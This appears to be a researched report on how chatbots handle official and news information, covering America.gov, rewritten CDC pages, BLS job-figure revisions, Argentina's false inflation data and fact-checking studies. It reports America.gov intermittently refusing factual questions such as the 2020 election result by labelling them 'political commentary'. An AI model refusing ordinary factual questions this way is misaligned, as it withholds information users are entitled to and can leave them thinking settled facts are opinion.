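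CNN's Daniel Dale ran a similar check, summarized in Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The chatbot gave the certified electoral count of 306 votes for Biden and 232 for Trump, and said that official data did not support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), found that the answers were generally based on government records, even when those records contradicted the administration.

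### Answers, refusals and more answers

The chatbot then began to refuse some of the same questions. The refusals came and went over about a day and a half, and different users got different responses at the same time. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, tracked the changes with colleagues in several states.

| When | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | Answered with BLS data (Legum) |
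| Tuesday, while Trump was still speaking | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refused as "political questions" (ABC News) |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused (Legum) |
| Tuesday evening | Questions of this kind | Answered again (Legum) |
| Wednesday morning | 2020 election | Refused for some users, answered for others (Lotz) |
| Wednesday morning | Inflation under Biden | Refused (Raw Story) |
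| Wednesday, time not given | Inflation under Biden | Answered with BLS data (The Straits Times) |
| Wednesday, late afternoon | 2020 election | Answered again (Lotz) |

The chatbot's answer about inflation on Wednesday was as direct as any from the first day. It said that the official consumer price index does not support Trump's frequent claim that the United States had its worst inflation ever under Biden. Dale got a refusal on the same topic that morning, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot kept answering inflation questions for most people or stopped and then resumed.

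Nobody outside the government has established why the responses changed. Dale suspected the administration had altered the chatbot to stop it from correcting the president, and Legum called the refusals censorship, but neither had seen the chatbot's settings. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's restrictions. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide the most accurate information.

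David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about the 2020 election may be close to what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. The site may also sometimes repeat a stored response, since it can reuse some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could explain the pattern but said the restrictions might also favor what the president or his party wants.

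Chance and stored answers are a good explanation for why a reporter in one state got a refusal while a colleague in Arkansas got the election result. They don't explain as well why refusals became common during the launch event, just as the first embarrassing answers were circulating. A new instruction to avoid politics would fit that timing, and if it was vaguely worded, the models might well have applied it to grocery prices only some of the time. But reporters were also asking far more political questions by then, so they would have noticed more refusals even if nobody had changed the settings.

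The difference almost certainly came from the service, whether from its instructions, its models or its stored answers. The election records and price data on government websites are very unlikely to have disappeared on Tuesday, returned that evening and disappeared again on Wednesday morning. This counts against the strong claim about the information ecosystem, because the answers changed while the sources stayed the same. A chatbot's operator also matters, because it can decide which facts from the sources people hear without changing the model or the sources.

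The refusals contained no false statement about the election, so a tester who left refusals out of the accuracy score would have recorded no drop on Wednesday morning. But Lotz's chatbot replied that it answered questions about "official information" and that election results were "political commentary". The National Archives publishes the electoral count, so the result is official information by any ordinary definition. A person who knew little about the election could conclude from this reply that the winner was a matter of opinion.

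### Old records and new errors

Trump presented America.gov as his government's chatbot, but most of what government websites contain comes from earlier administrations, courts, Congress and career staff. A chatbot limited to these sites draws on decades of records that nobody wrote with his claims in mind, which is why America.gov's first day went so badly for the president.

A chatbot told to use official sources also inherits their newer errors. If it answered a question about autism using the CDC's November 2025 wording, it would tell parents that studies have not ruled out a link with vaccines, and it would be following its instructions perfectly. That rule does not distinguish a page that scientists wrote from one that political appointees rewrote.

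Some official facts are much easier to rewrite than others. Each state certified its own 2020 presidential election result, Congress counted the electoral votes, and courts and archives hold records of both. Changing one web page would leave the other records in place, and a chatbot that retrieved several of them would find conflicting accounts. The CDC's position on vaccines and autism was on a page that one department controlled. When the CDC replaced the text, it also removed the scientific reviews, which were some of the official documents a chatbot could have used to identify the new text as wrong.

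Restricting a chatbot to official sources keeps out some bad information. StateGlobe's invented statistics and the Pravda network's propaganda could not reach America.gov directly, because neither appears on a government website. But the restriction also excludes the American Academy of Pediatrics and most foreign health agencies and newspapers, the sources that would expose an error by the CDC, so it protects users poorly when officials publish falsehoods.

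The average accuracy of the government's health pages can understate how often its chatbot is wrong. Suppose 1% of the pages contain a serious error, but 10% of users' health questions concern those pages, because politicians tend to rewrite pages about subjects that people are arguing over. If the chatbot repeats whatever it finds, about 10% of its health answers will be wrong. A test that samples pages evenly would find an error rate of about 1%, a tenth of the rate users encounter.

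America.gov's answers often attribute claims to official sources instead of asserting them. An answer that accurately reports the CDC's position is true even if the position is false, but a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism wants to know about vaccines and may not notice that the answer only reports what the CDC says.

### Health questions for two chatbots

Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, tested America.gov on health, where the risk of inherited errors is greatest. Within about a day of the launch, she asked it 37 health questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported that it got some things right and others wrong. She points out that its health answers cite agencies under Kennedy's control, including the CDC. The service's answers were changing by the hour, so the same questions might have produced different results a week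 later.

One of Legum's questions shows that the CDC's ordinary technical material could still support a sound answer about vaccines. In August, beside the head of the department that oversees the CDC, Trump had said that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. The chatbot replied that the United States does not require 72 shots and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians. It added that CDC materials describe protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

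In October 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics informally tested ChatGPT, a general chatbot, on the measles vaccine (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). The state had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year by then. The questions included whether the vaccine can cause autism and whether healthy food protects against measles. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and said the best available evidence shows no link to autism. It also cited the CDC's advice that children get two doses, the first at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years.

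ChatGPT therefore used the agency for the dose schedule without adopting its new position on autism. This was sensible, because strong evidence supports the advice on measles doses whatever else the CDC publishes. ChatGPT's training text probably contained thousands of documents from before November 2025 that repeat the old finding, and a web search would turn up doctors' and journalists' criticism of the new page. OpenAI may also have trained it to be careful with vaccine questions. Any of these would produce the same answer, so it is hard to say how ChatGPT arrived at it. America.gov cannot draw on outside critics because its designers limited its sources.

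The Pennsylvania testers also pushed ChatGPT to help them refuse the vaccine. When they asked for talking points to justify refusal to a doctor, it suggested bringing the child's medical history instead. When they asked for papers on the vaccine's risks, it said it would separate real side effects from findings that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then listed no papers. The vaccine does have documented side effects, including rare seizures caused by fever, and a parent who asks for the research and gets none may conclude that the chatbot is hiding something.

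These tests can't show whether chatbots rely less on the CDC since the rewrite. Finding out would require asking the same products the same questions before and after 19 November 2025, and recording which agency each answer cited and for what. Researchers would also have to count citations separately for each subject, because the total for the CDC could stay level even if chatbots stopped citing it on autism but still cited it on measles doses, food poisoning and everything else.

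### The case against deferring to health agencies

Kennedy thinks AI should make people less dependent on official experts. On the day America.gov launched, he told a summit of his supporters that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's and "free us from medical tyranny". He said that public officials who tell people to defer to experts would never dominate them again. For example, he suggested AI might contradict an official who claims that a vaccine prevents infection and transmission.

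Health agencies did make serious errors before 2025. In early 2020 the CDC sent out faulty Covid-19 test kits, and until April of that year it advised healthy members of the public not to wear masks. In March 2021 its director said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus, and the agency had to qualify her remark within days. A chatbot that followed only the CDC would have repeated the mask advice and the director's claim. Kennedy's example also has some merit, because Covid vaccines turned out to be much better at preventing severe illness than at stopping infection. But it doesn't apply to vaccines in general. Two doses of measles vaccine, for instance, are 97% effective at preventing measles.

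People who worry about the rewritten autism page and people who resent the advice of 2020 should therefore agree that a chatbot shouldn't rely on a single agency. They disagree about what an error reveals about the agency. The CDC reversed its mask advice as researchers learned how the virus spread, and other scientists could follow the argument. The new autism page contradicts 40 studies, and according to Houry, the agency's scientists were not involved in the change. An institution's normal work tends to correct the first kind of mistake, but the second kind may last as long as the people who ordered it remain in charge.

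A second opinion is also worth little if it comes from the same source as the first. America.gov cannot free patients from official medicine, because it uses only official sources. A general chatbot can draw on more sources, but it makes its own mistakes. In February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots questions on subjects that attract misinformation, including vaccines, cancer and nutrition. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

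When ChatGPT did give a second opinion in the Pennsylvania test, it agreed with most pediatricians. But it also explained each vaccine ingredient and offered to help prepare questions for the doctor or go through the evidence behind each worry. A parent can use such help to challenge a doctor's advice, even when the advice is right.

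## The US Bureau of Labor Statistics after its commissioner was fired

On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the BLS, hours after the agency had cut its estimates of recent job growth by 258,000. He said the figures were rigged. Nobody has found evidence of rigging before or after the firing. But the same figures have since changed several times for ordinary reasons, the agency never collected some others, and fewer Americans now believe federal statistics. Each of these situations can lead a chatbot to make a different kind of error.

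### How BLS counts jobs

BLS gets the unemployment rate from interviews with households, but it counts jobs with a separate survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) explains the method. Each month BLS asks these employers how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It calculates the monthly change only from employers that reported in both the current and previous months. The survey can't immediately include new firms, and a firm that has closed looks much like one that hasn't replied, so BLS adds an estimate of openings and closings from a statistical model.

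BLS also adjusts its job figures for seasonal patterns, which can turn a loss into a gain. Shops and delivery firms let temporary workers go every January. *Trust in Numbers*, from the economics newsletter Stay-at-Home Macro, points out that the number of jobs fell by 2.6 million in January 2026. Because that drop was smaller than usual, the seasonally adjusted figure was a gain of 130,000. Both figures are correct, but news reports nearly always use the adjusted one.

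The first estimate usually appears on the first Friday of the next month, after only 10 to 16 days of data collection. In 2024, an average of 60.4% of participating employers had replied by the first estimate, 89% by the second a month later, and 90.9% by the third. BLS revises its figure each time to include the late replies and recalculates the seasonal adjustment.

Once a year, BLS also corrects the survey against a nearly complete count of jobs, a step called benchmarking. The count comes from the unemployment insurance tax records that almost all employers must file with their state. These records arrive months too late for the monthly report, so BLS publishes a quick estimate first and a better one later.

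### Four answers for May 2025

A chatbot that searches for the number of jobs added in May 2025 can find four different official figures. June 2025 also has four, and they include both a gain and a loss.

| Date of estimate | Jobs added in May 2025 | Jobs added in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 139,000 | Not yet published |
| 3 July 2025 | 144,000 | 147,000 |
| 1 August 2025 | 19,000 | 14,000 |
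| September 2025 | 19,000 | −13,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | 13,000 | −20,000 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first figure for May is in the title of its short web article *Total nonfarm payroll employment increased by 139,000 in May 2025* (2025). Its July estimates are in *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted*. The release that led to the firing, *The Employment Situation* (2025), cut the job estimates for May by 125,000 and for June by 133,000, a total of 258,000. The February figures, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), follow the yearly benchmark.

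Nearly half of the 258,000 came from government employers, mostly state and local schools and colleges, which often report late. In July the bureau estimated that governments had added 73,000 jobs in June, and in August it lowered that estimate to 11,000.

The first estimates were also less precise than they looked. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, gives their margin of error as 136,000 jobs either way at 90% confidence. The range for May was therefore 3,000 to 275,000, which includes the current figure of 13,000. The range for June was 11,000 to 283,000, which doesn't include the current figure, a loss of 20,000. A chatbot that answered "about 139,000, give or take 136,000" in June 2025 would have been well calibrated about May.

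Experts and reporters confuse these estimates too. *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?* (Horrigan, 2026) calls 144,000 the original figure for May, although it was the second estimate. ABC News compared the new figure of 19,000 with the first estimate of 139,000, while BLS compared it with 144,000. A chatbot that retrieved all of these figures could conclude that somebody had made one up, when they are estimates for the same month published on different dates.

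Stating when an estimate was made resolves most of the confusion. "BLS estimated in July 2025 that employers had added 144,000 jobs in May" will always be true, but "employers added 144,000 jobs in May" was wrong from the start, as far as anyone can now tell. The latest estimate is the best answer to a question about what happened, but if the question is why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made a decision in July 2025, the best answer is the estimate its officials had at the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps superseded figures in an archive called ALFRED, which the FRED Blog (2025) used to compare the July and August estimates.

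The figure for May 2025 will probably change again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published a preliminary benchmark showing 79,000 fewer jobs in March 2026 than it had estimated, the smallest such correction since 2021, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. That lowers job growth over the preceding year by about 7,000 a month. BLS won't change its official figures until the final benchmark, normally published in February. If the final correction is similar and is spread evenly across the year, the gain for May 2025 will drop from 13,000 jobs to about 6,000.

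### The allegation against McEntarfer

On the day of the firing, Trump said that McEntarfer, whom President Biden had nominated, had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. He also said the new figures were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad. He cited the size of the revisions as evidence, including one of 818,000 jobs for the year to March 2024.

That evidence is weak. BLS announced the 818,000 correction in August 2024, less than three months before the election, and it made job growth under Biden look much worse. An agency trying to help Harris would hardly have done that. The 818,000 was also a preliminary estimate, and it had been out of date for six months when Trump used it. BLS replaced it in February 2025 with a final correction of 589,000, according to its *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024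 Benchmarks* (2025).

The revisions published in August 2025 were large but not extraordinary. Since 2003 the average difference between the first and third estimates has been 51,000 jobs, up or down. BLS lowered its estimate for March 2020, when the pandemic began, by 672,000. Horrigan ranks the June 2025 revision 23rd largest since 1979 and sixth largest since 2003, when BLS began using its current type of sample. The administration claimed it was the largest since 1968.

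McEntarfer also could not have rigged the figures alone. The commissioner doesn't help produce the estimates and sees them only shortly before they are published, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). She would have needed help from career staff, who could have reported her.

Similar accusations arose in 2013, when the *New York Post* alleged that officials had distorted the unemployment rate before the 2012 election. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated because the department's Census Bureau conducts the interviews used to calculate the rate. Bloomberg's *no false labor data before 2012 election* (2014) reported that the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the national rate.

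### Suspicion from the other side

After the firing, some of Trump's critics began to suspect that BLS was skewing its figures in his favor. When the jobs and inflation figures for January 2026 came out better than expected, some observers suggested that the White House had pressured the agency. McEntarfer, the fired commissioner, rejected this. She said that the same career staff were still running BLS and had made clear they would speak up about any interference.

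The figures support her. When BLS reported a gain of 130,000 jobs for January, it also cut its estimate of job growth in 2025, Trump's first year back in office, from 584,000 to 181,000. It has reported job losses in several months since the firing, as well as a jump in inflation related to the war with Iran. Economists who talked to NOTUS for *Trump's War on Labor Data Didn't Change the Economic Outlook* saw nothing suspicious in the report for December 2025. This doesn't prove that nobody tried to influence the figures, but if anyone had succeeded, the news would probably have been better.

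BLS has a permanent head again. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy, ran BLS for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who joined the agency in 2015, by 51 votes to 47. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) notes that the July jobs report, released hours before the vote, contained the largest downward revisions since those that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

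Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance with the research behind it. Outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise. Erica Groshen, who was commissioner from 2013 to 2017, welcomed him but worries about a plan to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. If the administration applied the plan to statisticians, it could fire them, and their willingness to speak up is the main reason to trust the figures.

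### Fewer replies, fewer staff and a missing month

BLS data has real quality problems, and most of them began before Trump's return. In the payroll survey, the share of selected employers that agree to take part and provide data fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says this decline didn't cause the revisions of 2025. Monthly revisions come from employers that take part but reply late. Employers that never reply may have more effect on the yearly benchmark, because how they differ from the rest can be seen only in tax records. The benchmark of February 2026 lowered the estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 0.5%, compared with an average correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years.

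After inflation, the agency's budget was 14.2% smaller in 2025 than in 2009. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) estimates that BLS's staff had also shrunk by 22% since the 2024 fiscal year. Thirteen of the agency's 36 leadership positions were vacant, including three of the five in the office that produces the employment and unemployment figures. BLS has since advertised jobs, but most are entry-level, and new hires will not quickly replace people who had spent decades on one survey.

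With fewer staff, BLS collects fewer prices. In 2025 it stopped gathering them in Lincoln, Nebraska; Provo, Utah; and Buffalo, New York, and suspended about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025) reports that when BLS recalculated past inflation without the three cities, the yearly rate changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average. But the test covered only those cities, and BLS hasn't measured the effect on the price indexes for particular regions or products. A chatbot can therefore state the national inflation rate about as confidently as before, but should be less sure about the price of one product or prices in one region.

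The 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025 did more obvious damage. BLS has no unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in the agency's history, and no monthly inflation rate for October or November. It does have a payroll figure for October, now a loss of 140,000 jobs, because employers keep records they can consult later. Interviewers can't reliably find out afterward whether someone was looking for work in a particular week.

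The missing October prices were a small test of the agency's independence. BLS had to fill the gap to continue its price index, and it used the procedure it had already published rather than improvising one, partly because a last-minute judgment might have looked like manipulation. That procedure wasn't necessarily the most accurate for such an unusual gap, but because it was published, outsiders can check whether BLS followed it, which helps them decide whether to trust the agency.

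### The cost of distrust

Horrigan cites surveys by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, in which the share of Americans who agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate fell from an already low 40% in June 2025 to 32% in September. The firing happened between the two surveys, but so did the large revisions and a lot of other political news, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall the firing caused.

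Horrigan thinks that declining trust in government has helped make people more reluctant to answer surveys. If so, a false claim that the bureau's data are bad could help make them worse a few years later, as fewer people reply.

In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the economic cost of the loss of trust. They used an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after an event and attributes the difference to the event. They used a daily index of economic policy uncertainty, based on the share of US newspaper articles that contain terms related to the subject, and compared its average for 25–31 July 2025 with its average for 1–7 August. Both periods run from Friday to Thursday, so regular differences between weekday and weekend news cancel out.

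Uncertainty rose sharply. Earlier research has found that such jumps reduce economic output, for example because businesses postpone investments. Applying those results, Bloom and colleagues calculated a loss of roughly $20 billion. The BLS budget was $704 million, and they conclude that preserving trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 spent on the agency. (Dividing $20 billion by $704 million gives 28, so the unrounded loss was presumably closer to $18 billion.)

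The result holds only if the firing caused the whole increase in uncertainty, which is doubtful. Trump announced new tariffs late on 31 July, and the weak jobs report came out the next morning. Either could have led newspapers to publish more articles about economic uncertainty even if McEntarfer had kept her job. Comparing two weeks can't separate the effects of the three events. The calculation also assumes that a short jump in a newspaper index affects the economy as past jumps did. Bloom and colleagues call the estimate "back-of-the-envelope".

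The study measured the effects of a president's attack on the agency, so the $25 is also not the return on giving BLS another dollar. More money would not have prevented the attack. On the other hand, the estimate counts only harm that comes from uncertainty, and leaves out, for instance, losses from bad decisions people make because they ignore good data. The study gives decent grounds for thinking that trust in statistics is worth much more than the agency costs, but the ratio could be far off.

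### Argentina's false inflation figures

Argentina is a proven case of falsified official statistics. At the start of 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics agency, after she resisted demands to hand over confidential details about the shops in the survey. For most of the next several years, official inflation was around 10% a year or lower, while private estimates were often above 20%.

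The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the official figures without the government's cooperation. From October 2007 to March 2011, he used software to collect daily prices from the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and built a price index for each country. His index stayed fairly close to official inflation in every country except Argentina, where it rose nearly three times as fast as the official index.

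The comparison with the other four countries makes this convincing. A supermarket's website doesn't list rents, bus fares or school fees, so an index based on it could differ from the official one even if the official one were accurate, but that would apply in Brazil and Chile as well. Several Argentine provinces also kept publishing their own price indexes, which showed much higher inflation than INDEC's and agreed with Cavallo's results.

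The government responded by fining private economists who published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began announcing the average of the private figures every month. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina over the quality of its data. The falsification ended only after a new government took office in December 2015. INDEC stopped publishing the index, introduced a new one in 2016 and warned people to treat its statistics from January 2007 to December 2015 with caution.

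A false inflation rate also distorts the statistics calculated from it. Suppose prices rise by 20% a year for four years, but the official rate is 8%. Prices then slightly more than double, while the official index rises by 36%. If wages rise by 70% over the same period, workers can buy about 18% less than before, but adjusting wages with the official index would wrongly suggest that they can buy 25% more. A model that had learned that Argentina's official inflation rate was unreliable could still repeat false figures for real wages or poverty without linking them to that rate.

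Outsiders could detect a similar fraud in the United States, but more easily for some figures than others. Anyone can collect prices from websites and compare them with the official inflation figures. Payroll figures eventually have to match tax records that employers file with the 50 states, so a false figure would be hard to sustain for more than about a year. The unemployment rate is the most vulnerable to fraud because few organizations could afford to interview 60,000 households a month to check it.

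### Getting the right official figure into an answer

A model can also misreport a statistic that the agency got right. Working from memory, it may give the first estimate rather than the revised one because the first made the headlines. It may also confuse the number of jobs with the monthly change, or an adjusted figure with an unadjusted one. A search tool doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes, since all the figures for May 2025 come from genuine BLS documents.

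The IMF's StatGPT uses a language model to turn a question into a database query, so the number in the answer comes from the database instead of the model's memory. This should largely prevent misremembered and invented figures. The model still has to choose the right series and date, and if the database keeps only the latest estimates, StatGPT can't answer a question about what BLS reported in July 2025.

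A useful test of such tools would include questions about several versions of the same statistic, such as the number of jobs added in May 2025 as first reported, as reported on 1 August and as BLS estimates it now. A model that answered 13,000 every time would be giving the latest figure but failing to account for revisions. A tool like StatGPT, connected to INDEC's database in 2010, could have passed such a test and still misinformed users about inflation, because the official figures understated it.

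### Revised, missing, distrusted and false figures

When an agency revises a figure, the new estimate is usually closer to the truth, and the model's task is to find it and give its date. The agency has made the evidence public and free, so errors here are mostly the fault of the model or its search tool. The one exception is a model that has no search tool and whose training ended before the revision, but its answer can still note that early estimates often change.

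When a figure is missing, a model should decline to give one, at least at first. If a user asks for the US unemployment rate in October 2025, the true answer is that BLS never measured it. The model could add that the rate was 4.5% in November, as long as it doesn't present that as October's rate. A model could easily get this wrong, because a number between the September and November rates would look plausible and nobody could prove it false.

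The payroll estimate of 1 August 2025 did not become less accurate when Trump called it rigged later that day. But the accusation soon appeared in print far more often than any explanation of late survey replies from schools. The American Statistical Association counted 114 articles about the firing from at least 86 outlets in four days. A model that treated this volume of coverage as evidence would become less confident in a sound figure. If it repeated the accusation without adding that nobody had substantiated it, it could make its users less confident too.

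A model limited to INDEC's statistics would have had little evidence that the inflation rate was false. Only supermarket websites, provincial statistics offices and private economists, some of whom the government was fining, could have corrected the rate. How far a model should discount a doubtful source is a separate problem, but it needs figures from another source to discount one at all.

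## What chatbots say about news before reporters have checked it

Unlike BLS's corrections to its early estimates, corrections to the news don't follow a published schedule. A false story can circulate for days before a reporter or fact-checker looks into it, and until then a chatbot that searches the web may find only people repeating it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, compared chatbots' answers from before and after it published a check. Chatbots also draw readers away from the newsrooms that do this checking, which could leave more stories unchecked.

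### Answers before and after a fact check

Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims that were spreading online, first before it published its own articles about them and again afterwards. It counted 39 major errors. Multiple models gave false information both before and after publication, so publishing a fact-check did not reliably correct the answers.

One of the fakes followed a real incident in which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair plane. A picture then spread that seemed to show the cabin and the broken window. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* explains that the picture is AI-generated and doesn't match real photos of the damage. Most of the models called the picture real. A chatbot that looked up the story would have found reports confirming the incident, but those reports were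 not evidence that the picture was real.

Another example was a set of fake video news reports that imitated the voice of Sky News' political editor. They claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass", and that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had banned him from the country. Full Fact found no evidence that Mamdani had made the remark, and there was no ban. In the trial, Grok corrected one error about the story and introduced another.

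Grok had also failed on a third example months earlier. In March 2026, someone posted a video on X, Musk's social network, of a fire that destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Grok described it as showing "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building", according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). It also wrongly labelled a genuine photo of the fire as AI-generated. British news outlets had published plenty of reports and pictures of the fire, so a lack of reporting doesn't explain these mistakes.

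Pictures are probably harder than written claims for a chatbot to check. Searching for the words in the Mamdani story will bring up a fact check if there is one. To find an article about a fake photo, a chatbot has to work out what the photo is supposed to show or search by image, so it may miss a fact check that is already online.

A correction attached to the false post avoids that problem. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) follows Grok's replies about a fake video from June 2025. X lets users write corrections, called community notes, that appear under posts. The earliest screenshot of the note on this video dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. But even with the note available, Grok still said in some replies that the footage appeared real.

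NewsGuard's monthly audits also suggest that chatbots do worse when fact-checkers haven't caught up with the news. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) found that the 11 chatbots tested repeated false claims in 20% of their answers and gave no answer in another 5%. The combined failure rate of 25% was well below the 40% in June, when Israel and Iran were at war and news was outpacing published fact checks. In August, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, compared with 18% a year earlier. Such large monthly swings probably have more to do with which claims were in the news than with the models.

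NewsGuard tests each claim in the month it is spreading. Models start citing debunks once they are published, so repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* acknowledges. This makes the audits hard for others to confirm. NewsGuard does give researchers newer claims to test on request, which partly answers the complaint from Alyukov and colleagues that it does not share its questions.

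The largest effect of a fact check comes from an experiment in which researchers gave the check to the model. They asked models to judge political claims and supplied the most relevant summaries from a database of articles by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each type of verdict, it combines the share of the model's verdicts that are right with the share of claims deserving that verdict that the model finds. It then averages the results across the types.

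The researchers concluded that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. This is close to the strong claim that truthfulness is a property of the information ecosystem, but the experiment doesn't quite support it. PolitiFact had already judged the claims, so the summaries more or less contained the answers. The result shows that models can use a verdict they are given, but it provides little evidence about what they do when no verdict exists, or when they have to find it themselves among pages that disagree.

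### Twenty-two questions, every day for ten weeks

Full Fact has also started testing chatbots on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then graded by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, some simple and factual, others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

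The graders used five criteria. Factuality is whether an answer's claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency includes citing good sources and communicating uncertainty. Timeliness is whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot accounts for the possibility that its information is out of date. Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the same question. Civic responsibility covers being balanced on questions that matter for democracy and not amplifying misinformation.

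The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic subjects. But some presented outdated information as current, such as a policy or figure that had since changed. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, voters must show identification at council elections in England but not in Scotland, so an answer that gives only the English rule would misinform a Scottish voter, even though it is correct for most people in the UK.

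Asking a chatbot the same question every day helps to show where an error comes from. If it gets a rule about asylum support wrong on Sunday and right on Monday while the government's page stays the same, the page didn't cause the error. The same is true of America.gov's changing answers. A single test would miss the change. A chatbot that is right on five days out of seven is 71% accurate on that question, but a single test will give either 100% or 0%.

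Repetition doesn't make up for having only 22 questions, though. Each question is worth about 4.5 percentage points of a chatbot's score, so two chatbots could easily swap ranks if Full Fact replaced a few. The benchmark is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than about which chatbot to use. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

### Errors in the reporting and errors added to it

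A chatbot's answer about the news can be false because the reporting was false or because the chatbot misrepresented accurate reporting. The first happened during the Israel–Iran war. Posts on X claimed that flight data showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and the Australian site news.com.au then ran stories about mysterious Chinese planes flying into Iran. Six days after the first post, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim, and six repeated it as fact.

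A chatbot that relied on a national newspaper rather than anonymous accounts would have followed a sensible rule and still been wrong. The newspapers made this error more likely but not unavoidable, since five of the 11 chatbots did not repeat the claim even though they could presumably search much the same web.

The BBC measured the second kind of error in a study published in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then reviewed the answers. Nieman Lab reports that 51% of the answers had significant issues and 19% introduced factual errors. It also reports that 13% of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

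The quotations are the clearest evidence in the study, because the chatbot only had to copy the right words from the article. Newsrooms edit stories after publishing them, so a few of the missing quotations may have come from earlier versions, but chatbot errors probably account for most of that 13%.

A much larger study, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four chatbots, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports sourcing problems in 31%, inaccuracies in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini did worst, with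 significant issues in 76% of its answers.

The 45% covers more than false answers. A chatbot that gives the right election result but credits it to the wrong broadcaster has a sourcing problem, so its answer would count too. The 20% is the figure to compare with other measures of accuracy. The three percentages add up to 65, which is more than 45, so many answers must have had more than one problem.

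Several of the errors came from old information. Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post about the study, reports that the chatbots still named Francis when the broadcasters asked who the pope was, some time after the election of Leo XIV. Copilot did so in an answer that also mentioned Francis's death. An answer about bird flu relied on a BBC article that was nearly 20 years old. The article may have been accurate when the BBC published it, but the chatbot treated it as current news.

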